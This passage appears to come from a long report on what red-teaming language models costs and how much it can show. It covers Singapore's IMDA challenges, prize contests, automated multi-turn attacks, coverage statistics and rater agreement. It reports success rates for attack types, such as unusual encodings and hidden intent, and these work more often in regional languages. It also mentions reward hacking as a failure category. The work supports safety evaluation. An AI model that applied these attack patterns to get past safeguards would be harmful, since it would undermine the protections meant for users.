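Appen later tested the successors of all four models with the same 726 prompts. Twelve people rated each of the 2,904 new replies. At 30 seconds each, those 34,848 ratings would take about 290 hours. Reusing the prompts with a smaller panel cut the estimated total from 577 hours to 290, all of it spent on rating.

The new ratings were worth having. The share of replies that raters found harmful rose by 8 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 10 points between two versions of Claude, while it fell by 7 points for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The GPT figure combines an 18-point rise for prompts with images and a 4-point fall for text. A developer who had relied on the older results, or retested only with text, would have missed the change. (The panel was smaller in the second round, and a change of raters could explain part of the smaller shifts.)

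A team that reuses its prompts saves money, but it is then running a benchmark. To look for new kinds of failure, it has to pay people to write attacks again.

### Before the first attack

The fixed cost is easy to underestimate because most studies count prompts and ratings but not the work of preparing for them. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, 5,000 human labels cost £312 ($416), or 8.3 cents each. The main round of labelling cost £162, a short test and a pilot round cost £72, and the recruitment platform's fee was £78. Nearly half of the money was therefore spent outside the main round, even though the task was simple and the study recruited through an existing platform.

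Red-teaming across countries takes more preparation. The fullest account is the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that organised the challenge with partners in nine countries in late 2024. The challenge tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in regional languages, and had four stages.

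The first stage was to define the harm. Partner institutes found experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, who met in two online workshops. Organisers asked them for at least ten examples of bias from their own countries, and the experts then voted on which categories mattered most. Indian participants put caste first. South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants chose age, because bias there tends to run against the young. Guidelines written for one country would have missed some of what mattered in another, so at least part of this work has to be repeated from country to country. Not all of it does, since Malaysia and Singapore, which both tested in Malay, chose the same three priorities.

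The second stage was to design the challenge. Organisers told participants to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers, and gave them examples of right and wrong prompts, since most were not AI experts. A successful attempt earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three. The scoring favoured fewer prompts because IMDA wanted short prompts that it could later turn into a benchmark. As a result, the exercise shows little about failures that emerge slowly over a conversation. At the in-person challenge, 86.1% of the successes took a single prompt.

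The third stage was annotation, in which other people checked whether the replies that participants had flagged really were harmful. The fourth was analysis.

| 2024 exercise | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Time for testing | Half a day | 12 days |
| Flagged replies | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted by annotators | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Accepted per participant | 25 | 6 |

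The experts who came to Singapore produced about four times as many accepted findings per person as the online participants, in much less time. But somebody had to pay for or organise their workshops, travel and in-person competition, and the online figure probably includes people who logged in once and left. Even so, turnout is a poor measure of how much testing an exercise achieved.

Across both groups, annotators rejected or disputed about two-fifths of the flagged replies, so each accepted finding required about 1.65 judgements. They accepted 49.2% of flagged replies in English and 67.2% of those in regional languages. IMDA treats this gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that other factors may have contributed. The gap may partly reflect stricter judging in English, because in the in-person challenge IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English replies, while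 one appointed annotator per country scored the regional ones. The percentages exclude attempts that participants didn't flag, so they are not attack success rates.

### Why annotation was the hardest part

IMDA concluded that "annotation proved to be the most difficult aspect of this project", although the workload looks small. Annotators from the nine countries had 1,380 flagged replies in regional languages to review, or about 153 per country. At 30 seconds a reply, each country's share would take less than 80 minutes.

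Judging was only a small part of the effort. Organisers had to find people who knew both the language and the culture, train them for half a day, take them through borderline cases and cross-check their assessments. For a batch of 153 replies, the training alone probably took longer than the judging would have at 30 seconds each. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025) adds that annotators had to be proficient in English as well as the regional language, which left fewer people to choose from.

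Thirty seconds may also be too little. Annotators at the in-person event struggled to finish in time, and IMDA found regional-language replies more complex to assess than English ones, partly because of poor translations. IMDA would have liked several annotators for each regional-language reply. Under the formula, a second annotator doubles the judging cost, but for a small batch, finding and training another qualified person costs more than the extra judging.

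For future exercises, IMDA recommends planning for the cost and complexity of annotation from the start and spending more time on guidance for borderline cases. This would raise the fixed cost but may save money overall if clearer guidance reduces disputes and rechecking.

### Letting software check the result

Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, avoided most of the annotation problem by testing for a different harm, the leaking of confidential data. More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract such data from simulated AI applications. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag contest, a cybersecurity format in which players search for hidden strings of text. Participants submitted the strings they extracted, and the platform checked them. Nobody had to decide whether a reply was harmful, so judging cost almost nothing in any language.

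The fixed costs remained. Each participant faced seven challenges in English and the same seven in one of 12 regional languages. Organisers machine-translated the challenges and interfaces, and partner institutes checked the results. The institutes also had to nominate participants proficient in both languages, who travelled to Singapore and trained for a three-hour contest.

IMDA sorted the attacks into four groups and calculated success rates per attempt. The regional figure is an average across countries.

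| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that hides the request's intent in a given language | 48% | 59% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 22% | 53% |
| Appeals to politeness, authority or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Requests presented as a technical or analytical task | 46% | 47% |

The largest difference was for attacks using unusual spellings and encodings, which worked more than twice as often in regional languages as in English. Attacks that relied on social conventions worked better in English. But participants used the same seven challenges in both halves, so what they learned in the first half could have helped them in the second. Results also differed between regional languages, as prompts that worked in Vietnamese did not produce comparable results in Malay.

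Results varied most in how long it took to find a failure. An early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, reports that one participant needed 58 attempts and over an hour to extract the data in English, but only one attempt in Khmer. The cost of finding a failure therefore depends on the model as well as on wages. If attempts succeed independently with probability $p$, a tester needs $1/p$ attempts on average to find a failure, so if a model becomes ten times safer, each failure costs about ten times as much to find. As models get safer, equally skilled testers on a fixed budget will find fewer failures.

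The 2026 format suits harms that software can detect. It works for leaked passwords and would work for some other security failures, such as an agent making a forbidden payment. It would not have worked for the 2024 exercise, because checking for a hidden string cannot determine whether a reply about caste is offensive. An organisation that tests mainly what it can check cheaply will learn more about its models' security than about how they treat people.

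### What developers report

Developers do similar work before and after releasing a model. In its documentation for the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against cyberattacks. For another model, Anthropic lists external red-teaming for prompt injection and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

Readers can learn from such descriptions what kind of testing took place, but not how much it cost or how much it covered. "External red-teaming" could mean three consultants for a week or hundreds of people for months. To compare two developers' efforts, a reader would need the number of testers and the hours they worked, broken down by language and medium, along with the number of outputs and how many people judged each one. A list of languages alone would be misleading, since a developer could list Swahili whether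 it tested 50 prompts in the language or 5,000.

Public competitions sometimes give clearer numbers. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming contests, reports that one it held with the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts in a month to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models. Participants succeeded about 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes, which is under 10 cents per attempt and about $2.77 per success. The work was cheap for the organisers because most attempts earned nothing. If each attempt had taken one minute, participants would have spent 30,000 hours on the contest and earned less than $6 an hour. The prize total also excludes the cost of running the platform and checking the results. A prize fund can't guarantee testers for a particular language, such as Lao, because it attracts whoever wants to compete.

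### Seven cents an attack

Machine attacks are cheaper still. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe a system in which one model attacks another over a conversation of up to 15 turns, changing tactics according to the replies. Testing seven harmful goals on each of six models took 42 conversations and cost $2.80. Each conversation cost an average of 6.7 cents, with 2.0 cents spent on the attacking model and 4.6 cents on the model under attack.

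The published breakdown doesn't list the cost of judging. Three models, one of which was also among the six under attack, debated each reply over two rounds and then voted. Judging probably added little to the total. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, and even a long debate between small models shouldn't cost many times as much as the attack itself.

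The breakdown also leaves out human labour, which is a more important omission. Shen and colleagues tested their jury on 34 replies that people had already labelled. It missed only one of the 20 harmful replies but wrongly flagged five of the 14 others. The sample is tiny, and they present the test as a sanity check rather than a measure of quality. Even so, a developer would need people to check at least some of the jury's verdicts before acting on them.

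Suppose a person needs five minutes to read one of these conversations and decide whether it contains usable harmful advice. At $18 an hour, each check costs $1.50, about 22 times as much as the attack. Checking all 42 would take three and a half hours and cost $63. With $1,000, a team could buy nearly 15,000 attacks, but checking them all would take more than 1,200 hours and cost over $22,000.

When attacks cost almost nothing to write, human effort therefore shifts from writing to judging. Nearly all of the variable cost is then $N\,r\,c$, and the budget depends on how many outputs people have to check. A team can hire more raters for English, but extra attacks in Khmer or Lao may have to wait for someone to check the outputs.

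The 6.7 cents also excludes the fixed costs of having people choose the seven goals, define success for each, and build a library of 31 attack techniques. These costs become negligible when spread over enough attacks in one language, but a team incurs them again when it moves to a new language and has to find out which harms matter there.

### What money does not quickly buy

A testing programme's *cost ceiling* is the most testing that its money and qualified people can supply. The figures above suggest that a well-funded developer usually runs out of qualified people before it runs out of money. Tasawong and colleagues recruited 50 annotators for seven Southeast Asian languages, with between 3 and 15 per language. All of them had to pass an English test and complete a trial round. A developer with three annotators in a language cannot get 16 ratings per reply, whatever its budget, without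 recruiting and training more people.

Requiring skill narrows the pool further. Kennedy and colleagues describe a public exercise in 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers then chose the team for a follow-up exercise from the 30 highest scorers, or about 7% of those enrolled. If the share of strong red-teamers were similar elsewhere, finding six in a given language would take about 90 volunteers who speak it. Six is roughly the number per country at both of Singapore's in-person events. Some harms also require specialist knowledge. To judge whether a Burmese reply about medicines is dangerous, a tester needs to know Burmese and pharmacology, and perhaps which medicines people in Myanmar can buy without a prescription.

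Higher pay can attract people who already have these skills, but it takes years to train a pharmacologist. In the short run, developers who offer more may mostly hire the same few people away from each other.

The material also limits how much work each person should do. In Appen's first round, about a third of the replies were harmful, so each rater read roughly 900 harmful replies on average. This figure doesn't measure distress, and much of the material was presumably mild. But raters who judged violent or sexual images and video at this rate would face a far heavier load, and protecting their welfare would require limiting their hours, rotating them between tasks or letting them refuse some types of material.

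All of these measures require spare people. If each reply had needed only three ratings, Appen's 17 raters would each have read about 170 harmful replies instead of 900. With only three raters, each would have had to read all 950 or so. The strain is therefore likely to be worst in the languages with the fewest testers, where losing one person to it could also end the testing.

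## How much can a limited number of tests reveal?

When a language has only three qualified testers, most of its test cells will get few tests, so a developer needs to know how much a small number of tests can reveal. The answer depends on whether coverage means the share of test cells testers have tried, the share of kinds of failure they have found, or the share of real-world harm those failures cause.

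These shares can be very different. Suppose a chat model has ten kinds of failure in Swahili, and one of them, wrong advice on medicine doses, causes 90% of the harm to users. A team that tests every Swahili cell and finds the other nine kinds has covered all the cells and 90% of the kinds, but only 10% of the harm. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, similarly point out that in ordinary software, ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

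### Six categories out of six

Counting cells is the easiest and least informative way to report coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for failures in six categories, such as leaking data, misusing tools and reward hacking (meeting a task's scoring criteria without doing the task). The paper defines coverage as the share of categories in which an automatic detector found at least one successful attack.

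Finding one failure in a category therefore counts as much as finding ten. With equal numbers of queries to one model, the system found 47 distinct failures, an older automated attacker found 23, and a collection of template attacks found 18. All three methods found at least one failure in every category, so by this definition they all score six out of six, as would a method that found only six failures, one in each category.

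Counting the categories in which testing finds failures can show when those failures are concentrated in very few categories. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement to cover all six categories, their system found 44 failures, all in two of them. But the count also depends on the model. If a model never misuses tools, testing can't find failures in that category, so the count can't reach six.

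Their results also show that a search can quickly reach a *coverage ceiling*, the point beyond which more testing of the same kind finds few new kinds of failure. The system found 47 failures with a limit of 1,000 prompts and 49 with a limit of 2,000. With no limit it found 52, after roughly 4,700 prompts, an estimate based on the reported efficiency. The coverage score was six out of six in all three runs, so it did not reveal the ceiling. The runs also do not show how many failures a different method would find.

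### Fifty clean tests

If a model fails in a cell with probability $p$, and the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean tests, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence any failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left standing is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

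If a set of tests finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tests, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A programme covering 20 languages, three media and ten types of harm has 600 combinations to test, so 30,000 tests allow only 50 for each. Finding no failures in those 50 tests rules out only failure rates above about 6%. A model that fails on one request in 20 would still pass all 50 about one time in 13.

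If a cell fails one of 50 tests instead of none, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 6% to 9%. That difference is small, so a tester has little reason to call a cell with no failures safer than a cell with one, and any ranking of the 600 cells would largely reflect luck.

The table shows what stronger conclusions would cost if, as in the earlier estimates, each prompt takes 15 minutes to write and three raters each spend 30 seconds on the reply.

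| A clean cell rules out rates above | Tests per cell | Tests in 600 cells | Hours per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50 | 30,000 | 413 |
| 1% | 299 | 179,400 | 2,467 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.8 million | 24,700 |

The last row would take one person about 12 years of full-time work in each language, for one version of one model.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% if no failures occur. The largest has 2,100, too few to rule out a rate of 0.1%. Kaur concludes that benchmarks can provide good evidence about common failures, but that developers need other kinds of evidence for very rare, catastrophic ones. The conclusion about common failures applies when all of a benchmark's prompts are taken together. AdvBench, one of the best-known suites,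 has 520 prompts, too few for even one in each of the 600 cells.

### What counts as one test

Red-team prompts are rarely independent. A team might fill a cell by writing five seed prompts and having a model turn each into ten variants. If the model under test refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others from the same seed, so each variant adds less information than a new prompt would. The usual correction divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of variants per seed and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $m = 10$, the 50 tests are equivalent to about 26 independent tests if $\rho = 0.1$, and about nine if $\rho = 0.5$. Even at the lower correlation, a team that finds no failures in the cell can rule out only failure rates above roughly 11%.

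Variants may still be worth using because they save writing time. At the assumed speed, writing 50 fresh prompts takes 12.5 hours, while writing five seeds takes 75 minutes. When the correlation is low, the team keeps half of the information with a tenth of the writing. But the team learns little from variants when the correlation is high, so it should estimate $\rho$ from its own results before relying on them.

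In the more extreme case of an adaptive search, Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial rather than 100. Suppose six testers each spend a day trying to provoke a harmful reply in Khmer, and all of them fail. The exact form of the rule then rules out only a success rate above 39% among such testers.

Even so, a single failed attack by a skilled person can be strong evidence that a model is acceptable. Suppose a tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because 90% of acceptable models resist the tester but only 10% of unsafe ones do. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds this far if unsafe models had a failure rate of 0.1% and acceptable ones 0.05%. But if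 the same tester succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are illustrative. To estimate real ones, a developer has to have its testers attack models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur reports that developers almost never publish such results.

### Borrowing from related cells

A developer can learn more from 50 tests per cell by combining related cells. Suppose the developer tests one type of harm in text 50 times in each of 20 languages. If all 1,000 tests are clean, the rule of three puts the *average* failure rate across the languages below 0.3%, compared with below 6% for each language on its own.

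An average failure rate of 0.3% across the 20 languages could mean 0.3% in every language, or 6% in Khmer and zero in the other 19. Pooling alone therefore leaves the limit for Khmer at 6%. To apply the lower figure to Khmer, the developer has to assume that the languages have similar failure rates.

*Partial pooling* relaxes this assumption. It moves each cell's result towards the group average, and moves it further when the cell has few tests. A common version estimates the failure rate as

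$$\frac{x + k\mu}{n + k}$$

where $x$ is the number of failures in $n$ tests, $\mu$ is the group's average rate, and $k$ reflects how similar the cells are. If $\mu$ is 2% and $k$ is 100, a cell with no failures in 50 tests gets an estimate of 1.3%, which is more plausible than zero. The item response model of Zhang and colleagues shares information between languages in a similar way.

The method works well for cells with typical failure rates but badly for outliers. GPT-4.1 mini failed on 32% of harmful requests that Derner and Batistič presented as images of Valencian text. At that rate, a tester would expect 16 failures in 50 tests, but the same formula would reduce the estimate to 12%. Fitting $k$ to the data would help if several cells stood out, since $k$ falls when cells differ widely, but a single outlier among hundreds of similar cells would barely change $k$. Testers should look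 at each cell's raw count as well as the pooled estimate, and run more tests where the two are far apart.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has found

These calculations concern how often a known type of harm occurs. Estimating how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered requires a different method. Ecologists have one because they face a similar problem: they rarely find every species in a forest and need to estimate how many they missed.

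*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods for estimating the number of undiscovered species to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs to find bugs. Each input corresponds to an animal caught by an ecologist, and each kind of behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. If the search has seen many species only once, many more probably remain undiscovered, but if it has seen every species dozens of times, there are probably few left to find.

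Suppose red-teamers report 400 findings in one language and sort them into 60 kinds, of which 20 appear once and 10 appear twice. The Good-Turing estimator gives the probability that the next finding will be of a new kind:

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{findings}} = \frac{20}{400} = 5\%$$

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula by leaving out one observation at a time. For the 400 findings, this means checking whether each one's kind appears among the other 399. If it doesn't, that finding would have been a discovery. This happens exactly 20 times, once for each kind seen only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimator while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

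Chao's estimator gives a minimum for the total number of kinds. With $f_1$ kinds seen once and $f_2$ seen twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least about

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 10} = 20$$

so there are at least 80 kinds in all. *The Rest is Silence* (2025) explains the same calculation for collections of music, and *Knowing when to stop* (2025) uses it to estimate the largest share of a chant repertoire that cataloguers can have recorded so far.

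The red-teamers have found at most three-quarters of the kinds, but the kinds they missed are rare and together account for only about 5% of findings. If there are exactly 20 missing kinds and they are equally common, each makes up 0.25% of findings. The red-teamers would then need about 280 more findings to discover half of them, and about 920 to discover 90%. A developer could use such figures to decide whether to pay for another round of the same testing.

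The total could also be much higher than 80. If 1,000 extremely rare kinds together made up 5% of findings, about 20 of the 400 findings would come from this group, almost all of them of different kinds, and the counts could look exactly the same as before. Chao's figure is therefore only a minimum.

The 5% estimate is also uncertain. By the usual large-sample approximation, it has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds however common or rare the kinds are, but its margin is 26 points for 400 findings at 95% confidence. The narrower margin is more realistic if the findings are independent.

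Böhme tested such estimators by running a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer adapted its inputs to what it had already found. But fuzzers can produce millions of inputs, while a red team may have only a few hundred findings. Software testers can also count how often inputs reach new code, even before they find any bugs. Lee and Böhme explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the chance that the next input reveals a bug is no higher than the chance that it reaches new code. Red-teamers have no agreed equivalent of new code, so a team with no findings cannot use this method.

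### How red-teamers skew the counts

Good-Turing estimation assumes that each finding is an independent draw from the same pool. Red-teamers break this assumption in some ways that raise the estimate and others that lower it.

When testers copy each other's successful tricks, the estimate can fall even though nobody has learned anything about the undiscovered kinds. If 400 findings include 20 kinds seen only once, the estimate is 5%. If one tester then shares a trick and colleagues use it to produce another 400 findings of a kind already on the list, there are still 20 kinds seen once, but among 800 findings, so the estimate falls to 2.5%.

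The estimate also covers only the failures that testers' instructions lead them to look for. An estimate from Singapore's 2024 challenge, which rewarded short attacks, would leave out failures that emerge only in long conversations.

Adaptation can have the opposite effect from copying. A tester who has found one kind of failure may then look for another, especially if a contest pays only for new discoveries. If everybody does this, every kind appears once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new kind is 100%. An organiser who wants to use the estimator has to record repeated findings, even if they earn no prize.

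The estimates also depend on how a team judges and sorts its findings. If half of the 20 kinds seen once are false alarms, removing them reduces the Good-Turing estimate to 2.6% and Chao's minimum from 80 kinds to 55. Findings that appear only once are often unreliable. Snyk (2026), a security company, had a model review the same code five times for bugs. The model reported 161 distinct bugs that were missing from the company's reference list, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. The count alone doesn't show which of the 80 are real bugs that are hard to find and which are mistakes. Sorting findings more finely also creates more kinds seen once, so a team should define its kinds before it starts counting.

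No published study appears to have used these estimators on findings from red-teaming a language model, though they could be tried on large attack logs such as the Crucible data. In one of the closest applications, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to list theorems and used a refined version of Good-Turing to estimate how many more they could list. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702) but had a lower estimated total (1,064 against 1,189). The method suits this task better than red-teaming because repeated answers to the same prompt are close to independent, and because researchers can use reference works to check whether two names refer to the same theorem but have no equivalent for harms.

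### Using two teams to estimate what both missed

Another approach, which ecologists call capture-recapture, compares two teams' findings. Suppose team A finds 40 kinds of failure, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A has found two-thirds of team B's kinds. If the teams worked independently, team A has probably found about two-thirds of all kinds, so the total is about 60. Together they have found 50, which leaves about ten unfound.

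If both teams had the same training and guidelines, they would probably find many of the same failures and miss many of the same ones. With 28 kinds of failure on both lists, the estimated total falls to 43. The teams have found 42, so they appear to be almost finished.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be. Theodoro estimated how many AI agents' actions were missing from several incomplete activity logs. With only two logs that had lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system on which the agents had worked, raised this to 269. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. In a separate simulation, when losses were a fifth higher for actions that the final state could not show, the interval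 contained the true number in only 19% of runs. The intervals were hardly any wider, so an analyst would have had no warning.

For red-teaming, this suggests choosing a second team that works differently from the first. A group of Khmer-speaking nurses working without a list of harms would probably be a better check on a security team than another security team. The two groups would still miss failures that neither could recognise.

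### From testers' findings to users' experience

Even a complete list of the failures that testers can find doesn't show how often users will meet them. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against each other but only 0.057 against the real queries. This gap is expected because the test sets imitate attackers, and Kaur notes that there is no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. *SCARCE* (2026), which estimates how rare jailbreaks are, expanded a set of about 200 harmful behaviours to roughly 2,000 by adding variants, but still judged it too narrow to represent a real deployment.

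Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas avoid the problem by applying Good-Turing to users instead of testers. If 400 users of a trial version each meet a failure, and 20 kinds of failure appear only once, their method gives 20/400, or 5%, as an upper bound on the chance that the next user will meet a kind of failure not yet on the list. The calculation is the same as for red-teamers' findings, but common failures count for more because more users meet them. The result measures the share of users' encounters with failures that involve unlisted kinds, which is much closer to real-world harm than a count of cells or kinds.

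The bound has had only synthetic tests, and it holds on average rather than with 95% confidence. In one simulation, 20 defects were equally common and each simulated user met one of them. With 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of individual samples, so a developer who treated it as a safe limit would have been wrong nearly half the time. That 53% rose to 57% with 50 encounters and 89% with 100. The estimate also falls to zero when no kind of defect appears exactly once, so 50 clean tests would give zero, while the rule of three gives 6%.

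Most real users meet no failure, and the calculation has to include them. If the 400 failures came from 100,000 users, the chance that the next user meets a new kind is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%. The 5% is then the share of failures that would be of a new kind. Complaints are a poor source for either figure, because most people who see a bad reply never report it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic records, such as crash reports. But a chatbot does not crash when it insults someone's religion, so a developer would have to sample ordinary conversations and have people or models judge them.

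### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A model that passes 1,000 tests may still fail when it answers millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. A query that appears safe often has a small chance of producing a harmful reply, so they measured this chance for every query rather than recording only whether a harmful reply occurred. They then studied how the highest values grew with the number of queries.

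If the riskiest query has a $10^{-x}$ chance of producing the behaviour, the method assumes that $x$ shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance ($x = 4$) and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance ($x = 3$), $x$ has shrunk to three-quarters of its earlier value. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of $x = 2.25$, or a chance of about 0.6%, for 10,000 queries, and about 2% for 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

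They tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is.

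Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model. A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies per query and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The method has not been tested under the conditions that make red-teaming hard. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets and assumed later queries would resemble the ones they had tested. Their attackers did not learn from the model's replies. The method also requires testers to define the harmful behaviour in advance, so it can predict that a known kind of failure will appear at scale but cannot reveal a new kind.

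This forecasting method would be expensive to use for harms that only people can judge. A keyword search can check 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries in moments. If the behaviour were an insult that only Khmer speakers would recognise, one rater would need about 833 hours to check those 100,000 replies at 30 seconds each, and the result would be a forecast for a single cell.

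## How far do people agree on what is harmful?

All these estimates rely on people being able to tell which replies are failures. If one Khmer speaker flags 6 of 50 replies as harmful and another flags 12 of the same 50, the failure rate in that cell is 12% or 24%, depending on which speaker the developer asked.

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often independent raters give the same verdict. Its simplest form is raw agreement, the share of replies on which their verdicts match. The table shows made-up verdicts by two raters, A and B, on 100 replies from each of two models.

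| | Model that often fails | Model that rarely fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say harmful | 40 | 1 |
| Only A says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 50 | 89 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The last three measures correct for matches that would happen by chance. They all have the form

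$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the raw agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance gives a negative number. The measures differ in how they define chance.

For Cohen's kappa, $A_e$ is how often the raters would match if each gave out labels at random, at their own usual rates. Each rater calls 45% of the first model's replies harmful, so they would match by chance on $0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 50.5\%$ of them, and kappa is 0.80. Each rater calls only 6% of the second model's replies harmful, so they would match by chance on 88.7% of them, because both nearly always say "safe". Their actual agreement, 90%, is barely higher, so kappa falls to 0.11.

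Krippendorff's alpha is almost identical to kappa in a simple case like this one. Its advantage, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, is that it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with scales, where it can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. (Appen's raters, who used a five-point scale, reached an alpha of about 0.80.)

For Gwet's AC1, chance agreement is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of replies that the raters call harmful. It is highest when the labels split evenly and falls as the split becomes more uneven. For the second model it is only 11%, so AC1 stays high. Savoldi and colleagues chose AC1 for their speech benchmark because their labels were so uneven.

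Kappa's fall, which researchers often call a paradox, is informative here. Between them, the raters called 11 of the second model's replies harmful, but they agreed on only one. A developer deciding which replies to fix would learn little from these ratings, and the AC1 of 0.89 does not show this. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) repeats the statisticians Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured and does not repair kappa.

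Kappa can also understate agreement. If one rater calls all 100 replies safe and the other flags three, they agree on 97% of replies, but kappa is 0. This happened with some pairs of verdicts in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters agreed on more than 97% of tweets for both scams and adult content, but the average kappa was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Scams were rare and also harder to label, and kappa alone doesn't show how much each lowered the score. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a study publishes the four counts listed at the top of the table.

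### What two native speakers disputed

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* gives enough detail to see the same effect in real data. For each of three languages (English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin), two native speakers scored 720 replies from six models. The table shows how often they disagreed.

| Question | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
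| Did the model refuse? | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Was the reply harmful? | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Did the model understand the prompt? | 5.6% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Was the reply helpful? | 9.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% |

The perfect agreement on refusals is weak evidence that raters judge alike, because software had already flagged likely refusals by searching for phrases such as "cannot assist", and the raters were all checking the same suggestion. The low disagreement for Yoruba is probably due in part to the models' poor command of the language, since raters can easily agree about a reply that just repeats the question.

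The study required a kappa of at least 0.60, and every combination of model, language and question passed. But similar kappas can reflect very different numbers of disputes. Qwen3 32B had a kappa of 0.66 for harm in Yoruba, where about 1% of its replies were harmful. With 120 replies, a single dispute would produce that kappa if the raters agreed that one other reply was harmful. GPT-4o mini had a kappa of 0.70 for harm in English, where 18% of its replies were harmful, which implies roughly ten disputes in 120 replies.

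These raters had an easier job than many because the prompts' harmful intent was explicit and everyone had agreed on written guidelines and worked examples beforehand.

### Ten raters and a written rule

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge harder material. They built a benchmark in 13 language settings from the text of AI regulations, so each item either broke or followed a specific rule. Five language models labelled the items, and an item stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them agreed. Zhao and colleagues then recruited people whose first or main language matched each setting. They showed these people a sample of 1,040 items along with the rules, and ten people judged each item.

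The percentages below compare individual people's verdicts with the models' labels. They do not show how often people agreed with each other.

| Type of item | Average agreement | Range across languages |
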